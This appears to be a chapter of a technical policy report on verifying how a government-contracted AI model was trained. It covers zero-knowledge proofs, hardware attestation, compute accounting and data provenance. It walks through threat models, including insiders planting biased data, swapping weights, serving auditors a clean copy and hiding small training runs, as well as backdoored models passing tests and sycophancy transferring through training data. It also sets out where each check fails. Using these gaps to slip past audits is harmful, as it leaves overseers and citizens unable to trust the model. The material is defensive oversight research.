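An auditor who replays training has to see the developer's data, code and weights. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. It is a file that shows someone carried out a computation as declared and reveals nothing else about it. Before training, the developer would send the ministry digests of its data, code and starting weights. Afterwards, it would deliver the finished weights with a proof that the declared training produces them. The ministry could check the proof in seconds on an ordinary computer. It could then accept the run claim, and also the weights claim if the installed model's digest matched, without anyone outside the company reading any of the conversations.

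An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement, even if it controls every machine involved. The difficulty is that making the proof takes far more computing than the training itself.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, and a checker can verify a product quickly. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies B by them to get (65, 87). Multiplying A by that result gives (239, 543), and so does multiplying C by the original pair. If the developer had changed the 22 to 23, the first number in the last calculation would have been 249 instead of 239.

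For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a trillion multiplications and the check takes 300 million. A developer who knew the random numbers beforehand could make two changes to C that cancel out in the check, so the checker has to draw the numbers after the developer has committed to C.

Most proofs for neural networks use a relative of this test called sumcheck, which works on committed matrices that the checker never sees. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, each with a fresh random challenge. Exponentials and other functions that aren't sums or products need a lookup table that lists every valid input-output pair. The developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

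These methods need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. GPUs round their results, so an honestly computed product could fail the check because the two sides being compared were rounded differently. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove the training of that version. If a developer trained a model in the ordinary way and then proved the training of a whole-number copy, the proof would apply to a different model.

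### One proved update

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system, later renamed VeriLoRA, that proves fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion parameters. It applies to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

A model with one weight can show what the proof covers. The model multiplies its input by the weight, which is 3, to get its answer. A training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 10, and the learning rate is 0.1.

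1. In the forward pass, the model answers 3 × 2 = 6, which is 4 too low.
2. In the backward pass, the software works out how the error depends on the weight. If it measures error as half the squared difference, the gradient is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8.
3. In the parameter change, the weight becomes 3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8.

The developer commits to the example, the old weight and the new weight, and proves that these hidden numbers satisfy all three equations. If it had recorded 4 as the new weight, the third equation would fail. If it had secretly trained on a different example, the new weight would generally not follow from the committed example.

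VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds on one GPU to prove an update to a 13-billion-parameter model on a single training example. The model had small added matrices in only one part of each layer. Committing to the numbers took up to 554 seconds more. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. In their survey of proof costs, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the proving time at about a thousand times that of the training step.

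A thousandfold slowdown would be prohibitive for pre-training but might be tolerable for the ministry. At VeriLoRA's speeds, proving one pass through 40,000 sample conversations would take a single GPU between four months and a year, depending on how much of the commitment work the developer could reuse. The developer has every intermediate state once training ends, so a hundred GPUs could share the work and finish in one to four days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost about $5,500 to $18,000. Longer conversations, or training more of the model, would raise the cost.

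### Folding many proofs into one

VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each step. The ministry would need about 41 hours to check the proofs for 40,000 steps, and the commitments would fill more than nine terabytes.

Folding reduces the proofs of individual training steps to a single proof. Checking a proof is a computation, so the developer can prove that it checked one. Given proofs of steps 1 and 2, the developer combines them into a new proof that both are valid and that step 2 began with the weights step 1 ended with. The new proof replaces the other two. Repeatedly pairing the resulting proofs in this way reduces 40,000 proofs to one in 16 rounds.

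*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the proofs for individual training steps into one certificate for each pass through the data, and then into one for the whole run. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. The paper reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds, but the survey lists the model's size as unreported, so the speed can't be compared with VeriLoRA's.

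The system also ties the proof to a list of data sources, with licences and quotas. The ministry could require that no more than 5% of the training examples come from any one supplier, and the proof would fail if the developer exceeded the limit. But this check would depend on accurate labels, because a planted conversation listed under the wrong supplier would count towards the wrong quota.

### Where the cost comes from

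Proofs of training began with very small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the early systems. In 2023, researchers proved the training of a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) with about a thousand parameters. The proof took ten minutes, after an hour spent on commitments. In 2024, a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes for each update of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA handled a model 1,300 times larger in less than a third of that time, although it trained only small matrices added to the model.

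Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining computational overhead to the mismatch between proofs and AI hardware. GPUs have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits and run on slower circuits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate value, commit to it and move it in and out of memory. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes. An 80-gigabyte GPU can handle them only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

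In tests of VeriLoRA at 13 billion parameters, opening commitments to the fixed weights took about 12 seconds whether the text was 64 or 2,048 tokens long. Opening commitments to intermediate values took about 7 seconds for the shorter text and 68 for the longer one. Long conversations therefore take much longer to prove, but a developer that fine-tunes one base model for ten ministries can commit to that model once and reuse the commitment.

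VeriLoRA's commitments rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Commitments built from hash functions are probably safer, and they may not make proving slower. Xia and colleagues found that, on one block of a language model, a hash-based version made the proof seven times larger but cut proving time by a third. The two versions also used different number systems, which may account for some of the difference.

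### Proving a score

Proving a property of the finished model takes much less computation than proving how it was trained. In the protocol from Liang and colleagues, the auditor first chooses a measure and a passing range. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so it can't adjust the weights to suit the test. Finally, the developer runs the model on the texts and proves the score. The proof takes the same amount of computation whether training took a hundred steps or a million.

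For a text of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete system may be slower. Even so, 3,000 tests of a 13-billion-parameter model might take one GPU less than a week.

The auditor could use such a score to compare the probabilities the model assigns to a reply that mentions appeals and one that doesn't. A fairness measure could compare the model's scores on two sets of questions that differ only in the name of the political party. The protocol can also report how well the model predicts a given passage, and an unusually good prediction suggests that the passage was in the training data. An investigator who had obtained one of the engineer's planted conversations could run this test on it without seeing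 the weights.

These proofs would help if the model had to stay on the developer's servers. The pipeline team could then send the auditor's questions to a clean copy only if it had committed to that copy. To show that citizens use the same weights, the developer would also have to prove the replies citizens receive. This is becoming feasible. Xia and colleagues cite a vendor's report of 53 proved tokens per second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

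Proving a model's score shows only how the model performed on the test. A model with a backdoor still gets a genuine, provably excellent score on every text that lacks the cue. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

### A plan for frontier-scale training

Proving every step of a frontier pre-training run is impractical with these methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate from Baker and colleagues that doing so would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In June 2026 they proposed instead proving only random samples of the calculation and checking the GPU's own rounded arithmetic directly.

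1. Before training, the developer publishes a digest that covers a private description of the recipe, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the recipe.
2. During training, the developer's machines record digests of six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices owned by the auditor hash the traffic on the cables between servers, which makes it harder to invent a record of training that never took place.
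3. Once the auditor has signed the finished record, it reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number determines which steps and which entries to check. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the chosen entries are correct.

In each matrix, the proof covers 4,605 random entries. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 10²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the chance would be 63%. Sampling makes the proof of a step about 82,000 times cheaper, but a whole step of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would still occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours. The researchers therefore suggest combining many small checks with a few large ones, for a run of 100,000 steps:

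| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A whole step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The whole scheme would add an estimated 2% to 10% to a $100 million training budget. Most of this would go toward making the run repeatable, and the checks in the table would account for about a third of a percentage point.

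This budget provides little protection against an insider who falsifies one step. Ten whole-step checks in a run of 100,000 steps have a one in 10,000 chance of including the false step, and the smaller checks would usually examine some other part of the calculation. The paper estimates that a heavier audit, with 500 to 1,000 whole-step checks, would cost $7 million to $14 million. Including it brings the total to between 9% and 24% of the budget, and the chance of catching a single false step is still 1% at best. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion. A pipeline team could therefore swap in weights it had trained elsewhere, as it could with a spot-checked training record, and would probably not be caught.

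Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of repeatable training on a 7-billion-parameter model and calculated most of the other costs. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. When they wrote, nobody had done this in a GPU's own arithmetic for a language model with even a million parameters, and they say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Another open problem is matching the bytes on the network cables to the numbers in the model. If all the training happens inside one server, as the ministry's fine-tuning might, the cables carry nothing useful.

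### Reinforcement learning and its graders

The plan covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every word. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start there because it is the simplest case, uses the most computing power and underlies every later version of a model. But the developer teaches the model much of the specification later, through reinforcement learning, and even a perfect proof of pre-training would not limit what the developer rewards at that stage.

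Extending the plan to reinforcement learning would require the developer to commit to the source of the rewards and to the random numbers used to generate each answer. The developer would then have to prove that the model would have generated that answer with those numbers. The researchers recommend beginning with mathematics and programming, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is right. No fixed rule can determine whether a reply steers someone towards a private company, so a version that suited the ministry would probably come later.

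Part of the gap concerns reward models, which take a request and a reply and score how good the reply is. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a score came from a particular reward model. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, a proof takes 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check. The proof also ties the score to one request, one set of weights and one configuration. A more generic proof stayed valid after the researchers substituted such details in six ways.

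With such proofs, the pipeline team couldn't replace the agreed grader with one that favoured a claims firm and report the scores as genuine. If training involved 100,000 scored answers, proving every score would take one GPU roughly 60 to 240 days. The work could be split across many GPUs, or an auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. The proved version of the reward model uses whole numbers, and when comparing two replies it preferred the same one as the original 93.5% to 99% of the time. The developer would therefore have to use the whole-number version during training, or some of the proved scores would differ from those used in training.

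A dishonest team could prove that its scores were computed correctly and then train on different ones, unless another proof covered the update. Many graders are also general language models that follow written instructions, so the ministry would need the developer to commit to those instructions too. Liao and colleagues state that they don't prove that the reward model itself is well trained, unbiased or aligned. If the reward model has learned to score short calls above complete advice, every score it gives can still come with a valid proof.

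### Insiders and the committed recipe

A proof of every step would be the best protection so far against the pipeline team. Even if the team ran all the machines, it could not add a conversation, skip a stage or swap the weights at step 300. But it could complete several valid runs with different random seeds and deliver the model whose quirks it preferred, so the ministry should fix the seed along with the data.

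The developer's leadership can still act before the proof begins, as it can with a signed training record, because a proof of fine-tuning takes the pre-trained model as given. Even for pre-training, the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues only commits the developer to its starting weights, and leaves a proof that they were random to a later version. Executives could also use the proof as an excuse for secrecy, arguing that an auditor doesn't need to see the data because the proof shows that the company followed its recipe and protects its trade secrets.

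For example, if the conversations from the engineer with shares in a claims firm were in the dataset when the developer committed to it, the proof will pass, just as a full re-run or a signed record would. If the ministry has accepted the proof in place of an inspection, nobody outside the company will read those conversations, so she is less likely to be caught than if an auditor had replayed the training.

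The ministry should therefore have its auditor read the data and the grading instructions in confidence, and compute their digests to confirm that the proof refers to the same material. The proof then shows that the developer trained on what the auditor read. Others, such as members of parliament, could check the same proof without seeing the material.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) distinguishes doubt about whether an automated decision's program reflects what people intended from doubt about whether the output came from that program. A proof of training settles only the second. Its equations include the recipe, the data and the weights, but not the ten clauses. The ministry could reverse clause 8 to forbid any mention of appeals, and the same proof would still pass.

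## Hardware attestation and accounting for compute

A hardware attestation is a signed statement of what code a machine ran and on what data. The signing key is inside the chip, where the developer's staff can't normally reach it. Attestation adds perhaps 10% to 25% to the running time, whereas a cryptographic proof of a fine-tuning step can take a thousand times as long as the step itself. But attestation is weaker evidence than a proof, because the ministry has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical custody of the machine.

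A developer could also train a model on machines that issue no attestations. An auditor can look for this with compute accounting. She adds up the work the developer's chips could have done, subtracts the work the developer declared, and sees whether enough is left over for undeclared training.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. The hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys that the operating system never holds. The developer could fine-tune the ministry's model inside one.

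1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software loaded into it. Engineers call this digest the measurement. If anyone has changed a line of the training program, the measurement will be different.
3. The auditor sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and the measurement.
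4. The auditor makes three checks, which Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, sets out. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match an approved program, and the random number must be the one she sent. Without the random number, the developer could send her last month's report.

Training also needs GPUs. Recent Nvidia GPUs have their own protected mode, sign their own reports, and encrypt the data they exchange with the processor. For older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model and the random numbers in the processor's protected environment, sending the heavy calculations to the GPU, and having the processor recompute a random sample of the results. Like other spot checks, this would probably miss a single false step.

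### Attesting a training job

The measurement covers the program but not the data it reads later. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the report to the whole job. For fine-tuning, the report contains digests of the starting model, the dataset, the settings and the finished weights. The auditor can compare these with the digests the developer committed to beforehand, without seeing the data or the weights.

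Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where an operator could alter a record after the program had hashed it and before it trained on it. To prevent this, the program hashes each record as it reads it. But training reads records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently every time. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore use a hash that ignores order. For example, if three records hash to 3, 5 and 7, multiplying them gives 105 in any order. Each record is hashed together with its position number, so an operator who supplied record 9 when the program asked for record 5 would change the combined hash.

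The tests used one Nvidia H100 to train GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and fine-tune models with up to 8 billion. Common operations took less than 11% longer than in the same protected environment without the extra measurements. Hashing records one by one slows a program substantially only when it does little else with them. It increased the time needed to calculate simple statistics on a large collection of books from 332 minutes to 577, but loading the whole collection into protected memory and hashing it once reduced the delay to a few seconds.

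Unlike replay, attestation doesn't require a repeatable run, because the report describes the original run. This should make it suitable for reinforcement learning, where a rounding difference can make a repeated run diverge from the original. However, the grader would also have to run in a protected environment, and the experiments didn't include reinforcement learning.

An attestation report can be accurate even if the program it describes was written to deceive. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that ignores its training examples and overwrites the weights with values someone computed earlier and hid in the data. The processor would sign a report for that program as it would for any other. They suggest requiring developers to split training code into standard parts, including one that calculates the gradients and another that adds some simple function of them to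 the old weights. The part that changes the weights could be limited to 10,000 characters, which an auditor could read in about an hour.

### Attesting the model that answers citizens

The machines that serve the public need their own attestation reports, because even a perfectly attested training job doesn't show which model they are running.

In the system described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the protected environment hashes the weights once, when it starts. It also creates a temporary signing key and gets the hardware to attest to that key. It can then, with little computation, sign each answer together with digests of the question, the model and the system prompt. One signature can cover a batch of answers, arranged in a Merkle tree so that each person can check their own without seeing anyone else's.

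Bicakci proposes a similar design for a public agency that uses a model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rubric secret, because applicants would tailor their applications to it, but an appeals board needs to know that the agency used the approved rubric. Each assessment therefore comes with a signed, timestamped record of the application, the model, the rubric and the result. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use this record to establish that nobody had switched the model or edited the score afterwards. Bicakci adds that the record does not show that the assessment was fair or correct.

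The benefits service could use such records when a citizen complained that the model had never mentioned an appeal. Better still, the ministry's website could require a valid attestation report from a server before sending it any question. Without that check, the developer could attest one machine and send half the questions to an unattested one. The auditor should also check that the digest of the weights she tests matches the digest in the public service, which would expose a pipeline team that had given her a clean copy.

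If the attestation report had included the system prompt, someone outside xAI could have detected within minutes the change made to Grok at 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025. The July incident might have been harder to detect. According to xAI, an update restored a set of old instructions, and if those had once been approved, their digest might still have been on the list of approved prompts. The ministry would need to remove old prompts from its list as well as add new ones.

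### What it costs on many chips

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared protected and unprotected runs on one machine with eight Nvidia B200s. Both work at Confidential.ai. They assumed the hardware was secure and measured only how the protection affected performance.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight chips, in 16-bit numbers | 13% |
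| Training the same model in 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its weights for each word, on eight chips | 11% |
| Answering requests with a 229-billion-parameter model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Answering requests with that model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on one chip with unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Answering requests on one chip with adapted software | Under 1% |

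The calculations run at almost full speed. Nearly all the delay in training comes from encrypting what the chips send one another, so spreading a model over more chips than it needs adds to the delay. The large slowdown on a single chip is a software problem, because the GPU sits idle while each word is copied out through the encrypted channel.

Frontier training uses thousands of chips in many machines, and the slowdown from protected mode at that scale is unknown. Normally a GPU can send data straight from its memory to the network. In protected mode, the B200's data has to pass through the main processor and its encryption first. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training. A new standard for attaching devices to protected environments should remove the detour, but it needs hardware and drivers that weren't available for their machine. The ministry can avoid the problem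 because fine-tuning a model of moderate size fits inside one such machine.

### Gates that hold back a model without evidence

Someone has to check the reports and act on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate, a checkpoint that every model, dataset or software package must pass before anyone uses it for training or deploys it. The gate first rejects unsafe file formats, since some can run hidden code when opened. It then verifies signatures on statements about the data, code, settings and machines used, and checks that those statements refer to exactly the file in question. It also scans the file for malicious code. Finally, it allows, blocks or quarantines the file and records why.

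The gate quarantines a model with missing evidence rather than refusing it outright. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public site with no signature and in a format that can execute code. The gate holds the model and lists the problems, and a person decides what to do next. The ministry could adopt a stricter rule for the benefits model and refuse to install anything without a complete set of reports.

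The proposal is four pages long and has no results yet. It relies on ordinary software signatures, so if the pipeline team signs a false account of its training data, the gate will accept it. Requiring hardware reports for the training job would fix much of this weakness, though Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could still get through. The ministry should also run the gate on its own servers, since a team that maintains a gate can exempt itself from the checks.

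### Who has the keys to the server room

Researchers with physical access to machines have broken the guarantees of trusted execution environments, so a developer's staff may be able to fake a valid attestation report from a machine the developer owns. Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

Software attacks are also a worry. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with an update, and the auditor can refuse reports from machines that haven't installed it. Flaws in the circuits usually remain until someone replaces the chip. In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, but they were considering attacks by hostile states, which have more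 resources than a benefits contractor.

The simplest protection is to keep the developer's staff away from the hardware. The ministry could rent an eight-chip machine from a cloud company with no stake in the model and have the developer fine-tune the model on it remotely. Anyone who wanted to tamper with the hardware would then need an accomplice at the cloud company. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that ties an attestation report to evidence that the machine is a specific, registered machine in a secured data centre.

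Under that arrangement, the engineer with shares in a claims firm couldn't add conversations after the ministry had approved the dataset, or swap the weights afterwards. Neither could the pipeline team, even with full control of the operating system, which these environments are designed to withstand. If the machines were in the developer's own building, the team might be able to get physical access to them, and leadership could certainly arrange it and hire specialists to do the work. All three could still put the bias into the data before the ministry approved it, and the attestation would then record the digest of the biased data.

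### Adding up the chip-hours

Attestations cover only the jobs that produce them. Baker and colleagues, writing about treaties between states, therefore give the verifier two tasks. The first is to check that declarations are accurate and that the declared work follows the rules. The second is to check that no large-scale computing was left out, whether in a known data centre or an undeclared one.

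Accounting for compute starts with facility records. Inspectors count the chips, note their serial numbers and install cameras to check that none are added or removed. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin almost immediately, while many of the more technical methods would take years to develop. Electricity meters show how many hours the chips ran.

Next, the auditor works out how many of those hours the declared jobs explain:

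chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves, is hard to determine from outside. Baker and colleagues cite a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the software. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declares one training run of 10²⁴ operations. If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run would take about 694,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation but only 556,000 at 50%. An auditor who assumes 40% when the developer has secretly reached 50% would miss nearly 139,000 chip-hours available for undeclared work. The opposite error would lead her to accuse an honest developer of hiding the same amount.

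An inspector could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but their efficiency varies with the type of work, the temperature and the age of the hardware. She could also record the pattern of power use during a job whose code she has read, and later check that the pattern stays the same. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could disguise training as ordinary use of a model, for example by accepting a 20% slowdown. A developer might also pad its declarations by listing a job twice or including calculations its chips never did.

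### Logs on the chip and taps on the network

More direct evidence comes from the chips. In the scheme Baker and colleagues outline, each chip would start only with approved system software, which would sign a certificate for every job. The chip would also count its certificates in storage that the developer can't edit, so the verifier could tell if one had been deleted. The chip could also slow down unless the verifier confirmed receiving the certificates. A developer might secretly add unmonitored chips to the same cluster, so the monitored chips would have to check neighbouring ones.

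Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between machines. They don't depend on the security of the AI chips, and engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. Around 100 gigabytes a second may pass through a tap on the links between servers, and about ten times that through a tap between individual chips, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in one to ten seconds. The auditor would therefore have to work from small samples. According to Baker and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of showing that sampled traffic matches the declared program, and only that program.

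The two approaches also conflict, because a protected environment encrypts the traffic that a tap needs to read. To use both, the developer would have to share keys with a secure analysis machine or switch the protection off during normal work.

Neither report claims that these methods are ready. Baker and colleagues expect chip-based and external monitoring to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. If that research succeeds, an auditor might be able to say with some confidence that a developer hadn't secretly trained another frontier model. Training one would take thousands of chips for months, which is the scale both reports were written for.

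### A training run too small to show up

The ministry has a smaller run to worry about. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. Suppose someone at the developer secretly fine-tunes a model with 405 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, equivalent to 40,000 conversations of 2,500 tokens each:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

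Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of that size. The secret run would take about 0.0006% as many. On the chips in the earlier example, at 40% utilisation, that is about 169 chip-hours, which 128 chips could finish in 80 minutes. It would cost around $340 at $2 per chip-hour. The same run on a model with 8 billion parameters, which might be enough for benefits advice, would take about 25 minutes on a single eight-chip machine.

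A total for the compute used will not reveal a secret run this small. According to Baker and colleagues, Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. One per cent of the operations used for Llama 3.1 405B would be enough for more than 1,500 of these secret runs. The methods also deliberately leave out violations that need very little computing. Baker and colleagues say that a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data would be within their scope, but a rule covering all of it might not be, because a developer could break it with so little.

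Restricting the network wouldn't help much either. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between them. This would make it hard to train a frontier model across many pods, but the secret run fits inside a single pod.

### Following the weights from job to job

Compute totals therefore can't rule out undeclared training, but the ministry only needs to know that no such training affected the model it received.

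Records tied to each job could show this if they formed an unbroken chain. The first job's report would contain a digest of the weights it started with and another of the weights it produced. The next job would have to start with exactly the weights the first one produced, and so on up to the model that answers citizens. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest linking reports this way, from data preparation to the finished model's replies. If someone took the weights away for 80 minutes of extra training and then put them back, their digest would not match any earlier job's output, however little compute the extra training had used.

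Someone outside the developer has to receive the chain as it grows. Liu and Sharma's training-record system, described earlier, sends its evidence straight to the verifier and never stores it on the training machine, partly because the files are so large. This also gives the developer's staff less opportunity to alter the files afterwards.

Every link in the chain needs a report, even for routine steps. Developers often average several checkpoints or compress a model before release, and someone could swap the weights during an unrecorded "conversion" step. The ministry should agree a short list of permitted operations with the developer and reject a chain that contains anything else. Secret training can also influence the model indirectly. An insider could use the 169 chip-hours to train a different model that favours a claims firm, then use that model to write the sample conversations or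 grade the answers. To catch this, the ministry would also need a training history for those helper models.

The engineer with shares in a claims firm could probably use 169 chip-hours on an ordinary experiment. Nobody checking the company's compute totals would notice the run, but a log of jobs by user would show that she ran it and on which data. If the benefits model's chain is complete, she can get her version delivered only by persuading the people who run the pipeline to declare it.

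The pipeline team supplies most of the declarations the auditor uses and could label such a run as a test or a failed job. Meters and taps owned by someone else would stop the team from hiding a large project. Only the chain of job records is much use against a small one, and only if the team can't forge the reports or influence which programs the auditor approves.

Compute accounting is more useful against leadership, because only leadership could pay for a second frontier model or an unlisted data centre. But executives who want the benefits model to favour the governing party don't need either. They could rent 128 chips from another company for an afternoon, and the developer's own meters wouldn't record it. The resulting weights would still lack a valid history, so the executives would have to declare the run under a respectable name or do it before the chain began.

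## Tracing the training data

Replay, proofs and attestation can each tie the ministry's model to particular data files, but none of them detects a bias that someone wrote into the files before the developer committed to them. To find out how a conversation got into the dataset and who put it there, an auditor needs a data history, a record of where each item came from and what people and programs did to it before training.

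### What the history has to record

For a web page, the record should give the address, the licence and the date the developer copied it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend stable addresses and timestamps, which help because pages change. Every filter or other transformation needs an entry with the version of the code and the name of the person who approved the result. If the data came from an outside supplier, the history should begin with the supplier's records, although Banerjee and Aarne think suppliers still need better ways to prove that their records are accurate.

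Another model will probably write most of the ministry's sample conversations. For these, the developer should record which model it used, ideally by the digest of that model's weights. It should also keep the full instructions it gave the model and everything the model wrote, before any selection.

The choice of model can matter more than anything visible in the text. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a fault in the open model OLMo 3. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model often switched to a wrong one. The model switched 12% of the time before a training stage that used pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and 32% afterwards. Almost nothing in the roughly 260,000 pairs looked like an argument with a user. Eleven conversations included a user correcting a fact,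 and none of them showed the fault.

In nearly half the pairs, however, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, lowered the rate to 0.6%. An auditor would have found nothing wrong by reading the conversations, but could have tested the models that wrote them if he or she had known which ones they were.

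### One batch, from clause to training run

Suppose the developer needs 500 conversations to teach the model clause 8, which requires it to tell people whose claims are refused that they can appeal. Claims firms make money from appeals, so the engineer who owns shares in one would like to work on this batch.

| Stage | What an insider could change | What record would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff interpret clause 8 in a one-page brief | Add a line about "professional help" with appeals | Signed versions of the brief, and the ministry's approval of one |
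| The engineer instructs a model to write conversations | Name the firm, or use a model she has altered | The full instructions and the digest of the model's weights |
| The model writes 2,000 conversations | Replace some with her own | A digest of the output, logged by the machine that produced it |
| A filter keeps 500 | Make the filter favour the firm | The filter's code and settings, and the 1,500 rejects |
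| A colleague approves the batch | Edit it after approval | Different digests for the approved file and the file used |
| Staff mix the batch into the full dataset | Repeat some conversations ten times | The sampling rules and a count for each conversation |
| The developer trains the model | Train on something else | A replay, proof or attestation |

She could bias the batch at the filter stage without writing or altering any text. Suppose the firm's advertisements were in the generating model's pre-training text, and the model mentions the firm in 40 of the 2,000 conversations. If the filter keeps 500 conversations, including all 40, the firm appears in 8% of the final batch instead of 2%. Every conversation still comes from an approved model following approved instructions. The evidence of bias is that none of the rejected conversations mention the firm, so a developer that deletes its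 rejects to save space would lose that evidence.

How the datasets were mixed is also easy to overlook. Tan and colleagues list sampling policies and dataset versions among the facts a developer should sign. Without the sampling policies, a list of files would not show whether the model saw a conversation once or ten times.

The brief is the only document in the table that a civil servant can judge without help. An official who knows benefits law would probably ask why a free public service needed a line about professional help.

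### Commitments and manifests

The developer can commit to all forty thousand conversations with a single Merkle root. If a whistleblower later gives an investigator a suspicious conversation, the developer can prove that it was in the dataset by supplying at most 16 digests. But a developer with something to hide would withhold the proof. The auditor should therefore keep the digests of all the conversations, which would take less than two megabytes, and search them for the suspicious conversation's digest herself. The search will only find the conversation if the whistleblower's copy is exact.

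Tests on the finished model can't replace this record. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can't reliably show whether a particular text was in the training data.

A manifest is a signed list of what went into a file. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes manifests for AI models and comes from C2PA, an industry group whose specification covers signed histories for photographs and video. The manifest for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, with a digest and a location for each. The dataset can have its own manifest listing its parts, and each checkpoint can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since, so a reader can follow the links from the model that answers citizens back to a particular batch of training data.

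A signed manifest can still be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which describes a similar system of Merkle trees and linked records, acknowledges that the system shows that the records haven't been altered but doesn't prove that the training was correct.

### Searching for known content

An auditor who has the data can search it for the names of claims firms, political parties and the developer's business partners. An ordinary computer can search forty thousand conversations in seconds, but a pre-training corpus is so large that it needs an index.

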